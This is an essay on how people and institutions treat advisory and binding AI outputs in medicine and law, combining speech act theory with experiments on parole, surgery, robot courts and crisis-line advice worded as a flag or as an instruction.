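# Advisory and binding AI outputs in medicine and law: how people and institutions treat each

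## Advisory and binding outputs, assertions and directives

Hospitals, courts, insurers and government offices use software to estimate risks, propose actions and, in some places, make decisions. Some of this software uses machine learning, which derives rules from large sets of past cases, but much of it is just a table of points or a fixed rule that a clerk could apply by hand. A doctor or judge may read some outputs and set them aside, while others stop a payment or start a treatment before anyone has looked at them.

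Hospitals can use software to check patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. The software combines a patient's temperature, pulse and blood results, and a hospital can use the same calculation in three ways. The screen can show "high risk of sepsis" beside the patient's name, or it can show "give antibiotics". The system can also order the antibiotics itself, so that the pharmacy prepares them and a nurse gives them unless a doctor intervenes.

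The two messages on the screen are advisory outputs because someone with the power to decide may accept or reject them. The order the system places itself is a binding output, which changes a person's legal or medical position unless someone reverses it. An output is still binding if it can be cancelled or appealed, because it takes effect first and whoever objects must then get it undone.

In practice this line blurs. Suppose the hospital lets doctors dismiss the antibiotics prompt but requires each doctor who does so to write a justification for a manager to review. Soon hardly anyone dismisses it. The prompt is then binding in effect, meaning that it is advisory on paper but people almost always follow it because departing from it is burdensome or forbidden in practice. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that an output is binding in effect. Doctors may follow 98 prompts in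 100 because those 98 are right, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Automation bias is a habit of the reader and does not depend on the rules and penalties that make an output binding in effect. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the overrides (human decisions that depart from the system's output) and at what happened to the people who made them.

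### From prediction to rule

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) sorts decision systems into four levels by how much they rely on an algorithm. At the first level, people decide without any algorithmic output. At the second, they receive a prediction, and at the third, a prediction and a recommendation. At the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome. "High risk of sepsis" belongs at the second level, "give antibiotics" at the third, and an order that the system places itself at the fourth. Everyday usage obscures these differences, as does the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that Albright cites, which defines an automated decision system broadly enough to cover every level except the first.

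The middle steps are common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article on Albright's work, gives lending as an example. An algorithm estimates how likely an applicant is to default, the firm may recommend refusing applicants whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and an employee often makes the final decision. In mental health care, clinicians may see a prediction that a patient will harm himself or others and then decide whether to admit him. McKay observes that the two ends of the scale still get most of the scrutiny.

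A prediction estimates a fact or a risk, while a recommendation names an action to take. Albright stresses that the data do not lead from a prediction to a recommendation. Someone has to choose which risks justify which actions, and people who agree on every prediction can choose differently. Suppose a hospital counts needless antibiotics as a harm of 1 and an untreated case of sepsis as a harm of 9. If p is the probability that a patient has sepsis, treating has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − p) and not treating has an expected harm of 9 × p, so treating is better whenever p is above 10 per cent. For a hospital that counts an untreated case as a harm of 4, the threshold is 20 per cent. If p is 15 per cent, the first hospital recommends antibiotics and the second does not, even though both have the same prediction.

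This is why Albright objects to studies that treat "the algorithm" as one thing. A study that compares decisions before and after a court or clinic adopts a system may mix the effect of new information with the effect of a new norm about what to do.

The scale sorts systems by their design, so it has no place for outputs that are binding only in effect. A recommendation that nobody dares refuse is at the third step by design but close to the fourth in practice. An output can also determine an action without naming one. If a hospital's rule sends every patient with a score above 80 to intensive care, the score alone determines where the patient goes. An output's wording and its force can therefore vary separately, and the philosophy of language already has terms for describing the wording.

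### Which has to match, the words or the world

Speech act theory is the study of what people do in saying something, such as warning, promising, ordering or apologising. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle sorts these acts largely by their direction of fit, meaning whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to match the words. He borrows an illustration from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife has written, while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. At the till the two lists are identical. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. If the shopper took pork chops when his list said bacon, changing the list would not fix his mistake, because his shopping was supposed to match the list.

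An assertion, like the detective's list, presents something as true, as in "this patient is at high risk". If the words do not fit the facts, the words are wrong. With a directive, as with the shopping list, the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something, as in "admit this patient". Searle adds declarations, which make something the case because an institution gives the speaker that power. An insurer with that power refuses a claim by writing "your claim is refused". The words match the world because uttering them has changed it, so the fit runs in both directions.

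| Speech act | Direction of fit | Attitude the speaker expresses | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | words to world | belief that p | ⊢ ↓ B(p) |
| Directive | world to words | wish that the hearer H do A | ! ↑ W(H does A) |
| Declaration | both at once | none | D ↕ ∅(p) |

In Searle's notation, the first symbol shows the point of the act, the arrow shows its direction of fit, and the next symbol shows the attitude (∅ if there is none). Searle calls assertions "representatives"; later writers mostly call them "assertives".

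Predictions are rather awkward assertions. If the software puts the risk of sepsis at 15 per cent and the patient stays well, that doesn't show the prediction was wrong. Only a long run of similar patients can show whether about 15 in every 100 fall ill. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the lectures from which speech act theory grew, the philosopher J. L. Austin wondered whether a forecast of someone's behaviour is a statement. Searle counts predicting as a kind of assertion. He allows the speaker's commitment to vary within that class, which includes both putting forward a hypothesis and swearing an oath.

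Directives also vary in strength. Searle classes inviting, suggesting and insisting as directives. A general who asks a private to clean the room is probably giving an order, while a private who asks the general to do it is making a suggestion or a request. Imperative wording therefore does not make an AI output binding. "Give antibiotics" could be anything from a hint to a command, depending on how much authority the hospital has given the software.

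Austin had drawn the line elsewhere, in a way that is useful for courts and public offices. A verdictive delivers a finding on evidence, a judgement that something is so. His examples include estimating, grading, ranking, rating and diagnosing, a list that fairly describes what risk scores do. An exercitive exercises a power or an influence, and is a decision that something is to be so. Austin contrasts the verdict "it is yours" with the executive "you shall have it", and assessing damages with awarding them. He puts advising and recommending among the exercitives, with ordering, sentencing and vetoing. On his scheme "high risk of sepsis" is a verdictive and "give antibiotics" an exercitive, which is the same line Albright draws between predictions and recommendations.

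Searle objects that the class of exercitives combines two different kinds of act. Someone who orders or urges you to become chairman is advocating that you do so, but appointing you makes you chairman without advocating anything. Searle therefore classes ordering and advising as directives, and appointing and vetoing as declarations. The order that the hospital's system places itself is a directive to the nurse who reads it. Entering the order is also a declaration if the hospital's rules make whatever is in the record the patient's prescribed treatment.

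Many official acts both assert a fact and change someone's position. A judge who pronounces someone guilty makes a claim about what happened, and the claim can be false. But once the pronouncement survives any appeal, the person is legally guilty whatever the facts were. Searle thinks institutions need such acts because they have to end arguments over the facts before they can take the next step. He classes these acts as assertions with the force of declarations, and notes that a judge can lie in giving a ruling, while nobody can lie in declaring war. Automated decisions often work the same way. An office that calculates that a claimant earned too much, and stops the payment as a result, has changed the claimant's position and made a factual claim that may still be false after the payment stops.

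### What kind of act is advice?

The fact that an output is advisory does not show that it is an assertion, because philosophers disagree about what advice is.

On the assertive view, to advise is to state something that bears on the hearer's decision. On the directive view, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, to advise is to try to get the hearer to act, relying on knowledge of what is good for the hearer rather than on rank. Joshua Habgood-Coote recounts in *Thinking Together* (2024) that Searle thought in 1969 that advising was closer to telling people what is best for them than to requesting anything, but by 1975 listed "advise" with the directives. Ordinary usage supports either view, since a gardener can advise a friend with an imperative, "water your seedlings after you plant them", or with a statement that watering helps them to root.

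A defender of the assertive view can read the imperative as an indirect statement that watering is a good idea, and a defender of the directive view can read the statement as an indirect suggestion to water. Habgood-Coote replies that the linguistic evidence supports both readings equally well, so there would be no way to choose between them. Some advice is also hard to read as an indirect suggestion. A financial adviser may set out facts relevant to an investment without hinting where the money should go. If Ruth advises Mark that there are frogs on the cycle path, and Mark does not know that the species is endangered, he may come away with no recommendation.

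Habgood-Coote starts from Searle's distinction between advising that something is so and advising someone to do something. The two differ in direction of fit. If advice that something is so turns out wrong, the fault lies with the adviser's words, whereas if someone ignores advice to do something, the fault lies mainly with that person. He rejects the view that the word "advise" is ambiguous, because a single use can cover both kinds, as when Jane advises Harry that he is going to be late, and to take a taxi. People also advise just by asking questions, as when a friend helps someone think through a move to another city without offering a view. He cites the linguist Miriam Locher, who found that in 280 online advice columns, 52 per cent of the advisory moves were declarative sentences and 31 per cent were imperatives that called for an action.

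He concludes that advising is a way of thinking together rather than a single kind of speech act. Adviser and advisee treat the advisee's problem as if they shared it, but the problem, the reasons that bear on it and the responsibility for settling it remain the advisee's. The cases in medicine and law may not require this positive theory, but they do require his negative result that a person's freedom to reject an output doesn't determine whether the output is an assertion or a directive. Both "high risk of sepsis" and "give antibiotics" are advisory, though the first advises the doctor that something is so and the second advises the doctor to do something.

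His contrast between advice and orders is just as useful. A parent tells a teenager who is leaving for a party to be home by half past ten, which is a house rule, and not to drink more than two beers, which is advice. The teenager can ask what would be so bad about a third beer, and if he wins the argument, the parent has to take the advice back. But he can only ask the parent to relax the curfew. Hobbes had already argued that the reason to follow counsel lies in the thing advised, while the reason to obey a command lies in the will of the person who gives it.

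This gives a practical test for software. A prompt works as advice if a doctor can ask why it appeared and disregard it when the reason proves bad, but it works as an order if the reason makes no difference to what she must do, whatever the manual calls it. One of Habgood-Coote's examples comes close to an output that is binding in effect. Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon and decides to follow her plan. She stops merely advising him when she starts telephoning early in the morning to get him out of bed and books his physiotherapy. Habgood-Coote also allows that talk of advising can mask commands or threats. He describes most advising as involving a good deal of back-and-forth, so it is doubtful that a one-line alert advises anyone in his sense. A chatbot that asks about symptoms and goes through the options comes closer.

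In *Directing Thought*, Henry Schiller disputes the boundary between assertion and directive. He defends a modified version of Bertrand Russell's remark that people make statements because they want their hearers to do something about them. Schiller starts from the view that a speaker's intentions determine which speech act he performs. He adds Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation, on which an assertion is an attempt to change the common ground, the information that the parties accept for their joint purposes. To accept something in this sense is to be ready to act as though it were true, and whether to do that is a practical question. Schiller concludes that whatever makes an act an assertion also makes it a directive to act as though something is true.

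The idea fits the sepsis alert rather well, since hospitals install such systems to change what doctors do, not just what they believe. But the argument depends on both of its premises, and Schiller does not deny that asserting and directing differ in meaningful ways. Even if he is right, a doctor can act as though a patient is at high risk in several ways, such as repeating the blood test or watching for an hour, while "give antibiotics" specifies one of them.

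### Whether software can assert anything

The discussion so far has treated the software's messages as speech acts, but it is not obvious that they are. Searle points out that one can classify or estimate without saying anything, for instance by putting all the As in one box and all the Bs in another. A program that sorts files into two queues does only this. If a speech act occurs at all, it occurs when words reach a reader, which raises the question of whose act it is.

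Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They require sanctions because they see assertion as a social practice with norms, in which speakers answer for what they say. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, fails the test of descriptive function if it has only had its initial training on large quantities of text. A model that its developers have further tuned for correctness, or for staying close to its sources, may pass that test but still fails the test of sanctions. By the same reasoning, a sepsis score would seem to pass the first test, because it exists to describe a patient's condition, but fail the second, because it cannot be sanctioned.

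Someone who holds that machines can assert will probably object to the demand for sanctions by arguing that a misleading system is sanctioned when users stop relying on it and developers retrain or withdraw it. A natural reply is that people also throw away a broken thermometer, and nobody thinks they are holding it to account. The two sides then disagree about whether accountability requires a party that can recognise a norm and respond to it, or only one whose behaviour others can correct. Another objection concerns uptake, meaning how hearers take an utterance. Schiller mentions philosophers, including Quill Kukla, who hold that uptake is part of what makes an utterance the speech act it is. If they are right, the fact that a whole ward treats an alert as a report on the patient counts in favour of its being one. Schiller himself works with the view that intentions fix the speech act,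 which implies that a system without intentions neither asserts nor directs, even if its sentences are fluent.

While this debate continues, doctors, claimants and courts respond to a declarative or imperative sentence on a screen or letterhead as they would to any other. They often have good grounds to, because a person or organisation vouches for it. Butlin and Viebahn discuss proxy assertions, which people make by means of an AI system. A hospital that installs a sepsis alert can plausibly make them too, since it vouches for the alert and a patient harmed by a false one can blame the hospital. Declarations require a position within an institution, which a program does not have, but an institution can adopt a rule that whatever the program enters in the record counts as the institution's decision. Orders do not require an institution. In Searle's example, an armed robber can order people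 to raise their hands because his gun gives him the status to do so. A program's outputs can get that status from the penalties an employer attaches to ignoring them.

### Three claims to test

These distinctions suggest three claims about how people and institutions treat AI outputs. Each can be tested with experiments, court rulings and administrative records.

One claim is that directive wording influences people more than assertive wording with the same content. Some evidence already supports this. Albright estimates that adding lenient recommendations to existing risk predictions in Kentucky raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. But it is hard to keep the content the same, because a recommendation adds a threshold to the prediction, and often the backing of whoever set that threshold. The cleanest test would compare "this patient should have antibiotics"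 with "give this patient antibiotics", but few institutions have had a reason to try it.

The claim that advisory outputs are assertions and binding outputs are directives is false if taken strictly, since "give antibiotics" is a directive that a doctor may ignore, and "your claim is refused" is a binding declaration. A looser version could still hold. When institutions leave people free to reject an output, they may mostly present it as a finding, and readers may come to hear even a plain estimate as an instruction once disagreeing has a downside for them.

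The response claim is that people weigh advisory outputs as evidence and obey binding ones. Based on Hobbes's distinction, people who are weighing an output should change course when they find good contrary evidence. People who are obeying should care little about such evidence and ask instead who issued the output and what happens if they refuse. The claim can be wrong about either kind of output. A doctor may follow advice without weighing it, and a person who receives an automated demand may treat it as a factual mistake and try to disprove it.

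## Surgery and parole: experiments on machines that advise and machines that decide

How people respond to a machine's output probably depends on how much influence, if any, they think it should have. Psychologists and legal scholars have mostly studied this with vignettes, short invented cases in which a person or a machine makes a decision and readers rate it. These experiments vary who decides, but they do not separate predictions from recommendations.

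Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked 240 online participants from the United States and Canada about parole. Some read that a supercomputer called CompNet decides which prisoners to release, and others read that a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives decides. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for CompNet or the committee to make these decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. The average permissibility rating was 1.80 for CompNet and 3.42 for the committee, a gap of 1.61 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

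The comparison was not quite even, though. All participants read that parole depends partly on the convict's remorse and victims' emotional testimony, and some then judged a machine whose listed uses were calculations, estimates and decision-making. They could have thought CompNet unqualified for this job without objecting to machines in general. Participants were also not told what CompNet or the committee had decided, so they may have expected the computer to decide badly, as Bigman and Gray acknowledge. No one rated a committee that consulted CompNet, although some US states already use software to assist with parole.

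### Surgery with and without a machine's advice

The same psychologists' medical experiments partly address both problems. They all use the case of Jason, a child who will probably stay paralysed after a car accident. A new operation can repair his spinal cord but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. Time is short and nobody can reach his parents. In most versions, either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp makes the decision, so HealthComp's output is binding.

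Participants preferred the doctor whether Jason died or recovered. They rated HealthComp slightly lower after a successful operation (2.71) than they rated Dr Jones after a fatal one (2.81). This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments and the fatal version also described HealthComp as lacking compassion. Bigman and Gray varied the outcome within a single experiment on drone strikes. The gap between machine and officer did not differ significantly between the version in which the strike killed the terrorist and the one in which it missed him and killed four children.

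In the experiment that comes closest to comparing advisory and binding outputs, 100 people considered Jason's case and chose who should decide. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp, so 96 wanted the doctor to decide.

Bigman and Gray describe this study as "relatively inconclusive" and advise caution. The sample is small, and their statistical test only rules out an even split between the three options. More seriously, the most popular option offered two opinions, while the others offered one. People might like a doctor who consults a second doctor just as much. Hardly anyone wanted HealthComp to decide alone, but participants had no information about how good it was.

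People chose differently when they had that information. Another 201 people chose between HealthComp and Dr Jones. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was 75 per cent, 72 per cent chose HealthComp, with no doctor to check its decision.

In a further experiment with 409 people, each participant rated only the doctor or only the machine, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. The higher success rate had no significant effect on the ratings, and the doctor still got better ratings than the machine. Everyone had read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, so those rating the 95 per cent machine could have worked out its advantage.

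| What participants did | HealthComp | Dr Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Rated one decision-maker after Jason died (1 to 5) | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Rated one decision-maker after Jason recovered (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Chose between them, both succeeding 75% of the time | 7% | 93% |
| Chose between them, HealthComp succeeding 95% of the time and Dr Jones 75% | 72% | 28% |
| Rated one decision-maker with a stated success rate of 75% or 95% (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.94 |

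If the aim is to predict reactions, I would be wary of treating the direct choice as the informed answer and the separate ratings as a mistake, because the two tasks resemble different situations. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy HealthComp can compare success rates, while a patient who learns that a computer has chosen his treatment usually sees one decision and no alternative.

Comparison with AI also changes how people see human decision-makers. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents estimated, in random order, how likely they were to face discrimination from AI systems and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. Those who considered AI first worried more about human recruiters, while those who considered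 human recruiters first worried less about AI. Hiring differs from surgery, but the result suggests that how people rate a machine depends partly on whether they are comparing it with a fallible human.

### A hearing before an algorithm

The largest of the court experiments found a much smaller preference for humans. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, recruited 1,710 people in a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story in which John Smith asks for a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and is refused. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decides, whether John gets a hearing, and whether anyone can follow the reasoning. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

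Algorithms scored 0.47 points lower than humans. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, they scored 0.58 points lower. Judging by the standard errors, these gaps are between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, compared with 1.61 standard deviations in the parole study. The two pairs of experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why these gaps are smaller. But Chen and colleagues told participants that the judge and the algorithm could both predict the risks of flight and further offences very accurately, which probably matters a good deal. They also asked whether the procedure was fair, and someone can accept that a procedure was fair and still think a computer should not be in charge of it.

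A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments. The story presented the interpretable decision as a flowchart that would let John work out how much each factor had counted. In the second experiment, the two effects together were almost exactly as large as the penalty for using an algorithm. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision and a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

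People thought the bail procedure fairer when John could follow the reasoning, even though he couldn't reject the decision. Searle holds that a ruling is also a claim about the facts. If so, people seem to want to be able to check that claim even when the ruling binds them.

At the hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the story simply states that the algorithm can evaluate his credibility and emotions. A real defendant might not believe that. Chen and colleagues also warn that a court could stage long hearings that never change the outcome, or offer soothing but false explanations, either of which could make an unfair process look fair.

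### Judges who take advice from software

Chen and colleagues say that in American criminal law, software usually advises and a judge decides. Their experiments tested only algorithms that decide alone, because they wanted to study the limiting case. They cite an earlier study by Ric Simmons, who found that people are sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms.

That counts against the view that people accept a machine as long as it only advises. A machine's recommendation made the doctor a more popular choice in Jason's case, but judges seem to lose some approval when they use software. Perhaps patients expect doctors to consult instruments and specialists, while people expect judges to decide for themselves. The studies also asked different questions, and a direct comparison would need the same participants to rate assisted and unassisted professionals in both fields.

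*Algorithms in the court* cites other research finding that people tend to trust human judges more than algorithms, or at least do not trust a fully automated judicial process. Distrust of full automation does not rule out trust in software that assists a judge. Outside the courts, some studies have found that algorithms seem less fair than humans, while others have found that it depends on the task.

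How people rate a judge who uses AI also depends on the survey question. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, participants rated the legitimacy of a judge's decision-making process on a five-point scale, then answered six questions about judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial. Someone could object to one judge's use of software and still have confidence in the courts. Participants also reported how much they trusted AI tools in the justice system and how much they believed judges trusted these tools. The last question seems to me especially useful because a person who believes that judges trust AI tools too much may regard the judge's final say as a formality, and react to an advisory output as if it were binding.

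### When the case is one's own

Participants in the parole, surgery and court experiments had nothing at stake. Bigman and Gray note that their participants were dispassionate third parties, and that the aversion to machines could be weaker or stronger if the patient were their own child. Participants in the court experiments had to guess whether John felt he had been able to make his case.

Vignettes like these measure whether onlookers approve, which matters to a government that wants public support for a new system. They don't show whether John would accept the ruling, appeal or fail to turn up for trial. Drawing on a large body of research in legal psychology, Chen and colleagues argue that people may be less inclined to follow the law if they think its procedures are unfair, but their own experiments did not observe whether anyone obeyed a decision. Similarly, someone who approves of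 a machine adviser may not act on a chatbot's advice about their own symptoms.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* also warns that if people already have a strong opinion about the right decision, their response to an AI may only reflect whether it agrees with them. This is less of a problem for comparing approval of humans and machines in the stories about Jason and John, because the human and the machine make the same decision. The overall level of approval is harder to interpret. John is never released, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would regard an algorithm that released him.

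Some surveys do ask people to imagine that the decision concerns them. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch gave each of about 4,000 people one of four cases: a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. They randomly assigned each person a human or algorithmic decision-maker, described the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and let the person switch.

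Overall, 52.2 per cent chose the algorithm. For the gift card, 56.4 per cent chose it, while for the traffic fine, 56 per cent chose a human. Accuracy again had a strong effect. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 per cent chose the more accurate option, and when accuracy was equal, people split almost evenly. Without any information about accuracy, 65 per cent chose the human. This suggests that people who know nothing about an algorithm assume it makes more mistakes, which may explain part of the aversion to CompNet and HealthComp.

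Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this, although their stories ranged from a $2,500 camera to ten extra years in prison. The studies may disagree because the cases in both differ in subject as well as in stakes. For example, a fine involves an accusation, while a gift card doesn't. The losses in both studies were also hypothetical.

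The survey also found that people tended to stay with whichever they had been given: 62 per cent kept an algorithm and 58 per cent kept a human. People who receive an automated decision and have a right to ask for a human review are in a somewhat similar position. If few of them ask, the reason may be partly inertia, and an institution should not take the low number as proof that the rest were content.

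General attitudes to technology predict these preferences only weakly. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) reports a survey of 610 people, recruited first among computer science students in Milan and then through their contacts. The survey asked whether they would prefer AI or human judgement in a criminal case, a job interview and a credit assessment. Trust in automation correlated at 0.18 with preferring AI in the criminal case and at 0.16 in the credit case, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in each. People who gave more weight to respect for authority were very slightly less willing to have AI judge a criminal case.

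The researchers define an AI system's authority as people's readiness to treat its outputs as "convincing assertions" about what is true and therefore about what it is better to do. This definition moves directly from what is true to what to do, without Albright's separate step of choosing which risks justify which actions.

### Role, accuracy and being heard

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machines because they believe machines cannot think or feel as humans do. In the parole study, they estimated that doubts about CompNet's ability to think accounted for about half of the gap, and doubts about its ability to feel for about a tenth. In the surgery experiments, doubts about the machine's ability to feel had the larger estimated effect when Jason died, but only doubts about its ability to think had a significant effect when he recovered.

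Bigman and Gray also tried to change directly how much feeling people attributed to the machine. Some participants heard HealthComp say in an expressive voice that it could experience emotions, while others heard it say in a flat computer voice that it had none. The expressive version made people credit HealthComp with a little more feeling, but their ratings of whether it should decide hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29). This was the other study that Bigman and Gray called inconclusive, and they suggest that an emotional machine may be unsettling enough to cancel any benefit.

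The court experiments point more towards accuracy. Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29.3 per cent of the fairness gap in the bail story, and beliefs about thoroughness 27.3 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12.0 per cent, and beliefs about whether John could voice his arguments explained 2.0 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. For example, a person who dislikes robot judges for some other reason might well rate them lower on accuracy too.

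People do care about being heard, since the hearing raised ratings. The 2 per cent figure concerns only the difference between humans and algorithms. There are hints that a hearing raises ratings more when a human holds it. In the first experiment a hearing added 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm, and in the second it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second experiment was large enough that a big difference would probably have shown up, but a modest advantage for human listeners remains quite possible. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower (4.30) than a human who held none (4.59).

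I think accuracy has the best support of the three explanations, at least when people can compare the machine's accuracy with the alternative's. The 64 votes for an assisted doctor are weaker evidence that the machine's role matters than they seem, because none of these experiments varied role and accuracy together. We therefore don't know whether the 72 per cent who chose a more accurate HealthComp would have preferred Dr Jones with HealthComp's advice. They might have wanted a doctor who could catch its errors, or worried that he would overrule it when it was right.

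Readers of the vignette also have to imagine what Dr Jones does with the advice. Presumably most picture him weighing it and then making up his own mind. It is not at all clear that 64 people would have chosen the same arrangement if HealthComp's recommendation had been binding in effect.

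## Crisis-line calls: the same AI output worded as a flag or as an instruction

The stories about Jason and John varied who makes the decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) instead varied the wording of a machine's advice and recorded what people did. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. They were to contact the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. In real life, a wrong choice could lead to a violent patient hurting first responders or to police hurting a patient who posed no threat.

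The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and some also mentioned that he was Muslim. The researchers assigned these identities at random, so two participants could read about the same emergency with the man described differently.

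A baseline group saw only the summaries. The other four groups also saw the output of GPT-2, an early large language model. The researchers biased one version of the model by training it further on just 2,000 short example sentences. That version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, while an unbiased version suggested it equally often regardless of race or religion. Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, writes that participants did not know which version their advice came from, or that it could be biased.

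Two of these groups, one for each version, saw a recommendation on every call, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two instead saw the flag "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", except on calls where the recommendation would have been medical help, which had no flag.

### What people did with each wording

An odds ratio is the odds of a choice in one condition divided by its odds in another, so 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds double. The table gives odds ratios for calling the police on an African-American man compared with a Caucasian man, and on a Muslim man compared with a man whose religion was not in the summary.

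| Output shown (clinicians, non-experts in the group) | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (102, 108) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation (87, 114) | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation (90, 103) | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag (80, 94) | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
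| Biased flag (79, 97) | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. With those recommendations, the odds of calling the police were about one and a half times as high for African-American and Muslim men, while biased flags produced no such disparity. Participants who decided alone also showed no bias, though Adam and colleagues warn that stating a man's race outright may not trigger prejudices that a name, a voice or a photograph would.

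Adam and colleagues also measured how closely people followed the output, using odds ratios that compare calls for which the model suggested or implied that police were needed with calls for which it did not.

| Output shown | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Biased flag | 0.87 | 0.99 |

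Suppose clinicians call the police in 20 per cent of the calls for which the model does not suggest it. An odds ratio of 2.82 means that they call the police in about 41 per cent of the calls for which the model does suggest it, and an odds ratio of 0.87 means about 18 per cent. Adam told Nadis that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people interpret the situation for themselves.

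The experiment shows fairly clearly that people followed biased recommendations more than biased flags, and less clearly that flags protected African-American men from clinicians' biased decisions. In their main analysis, Adam and colleagues estimate each group separately and find a significant disparity under one wording but not the other, which does not establish that the two wordings differ. The published confidence intervals allow a rough direct test. Among clinicians, the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 for African-American men could easily be chance (p is about 0.25), while the difference for Muslim men is less likely to be (p is about 0.03). The difference in how closely people followed the biased model is very unlikely to be chance for either clinicians or non-experts (p below 0.001).

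### Whether the wording made the difference

Both wordings were advisory, since no one had to follow the model or explain a refusal. Yet the recommendation influenced people much more than the flag did, so being free to reject an output doesn't determine how much weight people give it.

It is harder to conclude that directives influence people more than assertions do, because "Our model thinks you should call for police help" is grammatically a statement, and no participant saw the imperative "call the police". On the directive view of advice, the sentence is still an indirect suggestion to call them. Either way, the experiment's contrast is closer to Albright's distinction between a prediction and a recommendation in Kentucky's bail courts.

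The two outputs were also closer in content than a prediction and a recommendation usually are. The instructions already linked violence to calling the police, so the flag implied an action. A participant who completely trusted either the flag or the recommendation would have called the police on every flagged call. But the flag left open how great the risk was and whether it was great enough to call the police. Participants may have set their own threshold, in which case the effect comes mainly from who sets the threshold rather than how the output is worded.

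Flags can influence people even without instructions on how to act on them. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a small study of airline pilots choosing where to divert a flight, one version of the software marked slightly wet runways in red but gave no recommendations. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe enough.

A missing flag is also easier to overlook than a message that recommends medical help. The recommendation groups saw advice to involve the police on some calls and medical help on the others, and the odds ratio for following the advice combines both effects. If the effects were equally strong, each would account for a ratio of about 1.7, because 1.7 × 1.7 is roughly 2.8. The ratio for following the unbiased model's flags was 1.57, so the absence of a second message could explain nearly all of the difference between the wordings for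 that model. It could not explain the biased model's ratio of 0.87, whose confidence interval reaches only 1.33. The two effects may not have been equal, though. A version that displayed "no risk of violence found" on the remaining calls would have shown whether the missing message explains the difference.

Clinicians did follow the unbiased flags, which suggests that they were weighing them as evidence. Adam and colleagues tentatively suggest that clinicians responded differently to the biased flags because the biased model pointed to the police more often, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. But clinicians who saw the biased recommendations had the same reason for suspicion, and they followed them about as closely as clinicians followed the unbiased ones. If the explanation is right, people scrutinised a claim about the patient more than they did advice about what to do.

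I would not put much weight on this, because the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant. Clinicians may also have agreed with the unbiased flags partly because they noticed the same alarming details in the summaries, although the analysis is meant to adjust for differences between calls. Non-experts did not significantly follow either kind of flag, so they seem to have ignored the flags rather than weighed them.

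The experiment also did not measure whether a given man needed the police. It can therefore show that flags reduce the influence of a bad model, but not whether people make better decisions with flags overall, because a flag that people disregard does not help when the model is right.

### Health workers and four chatbot voices

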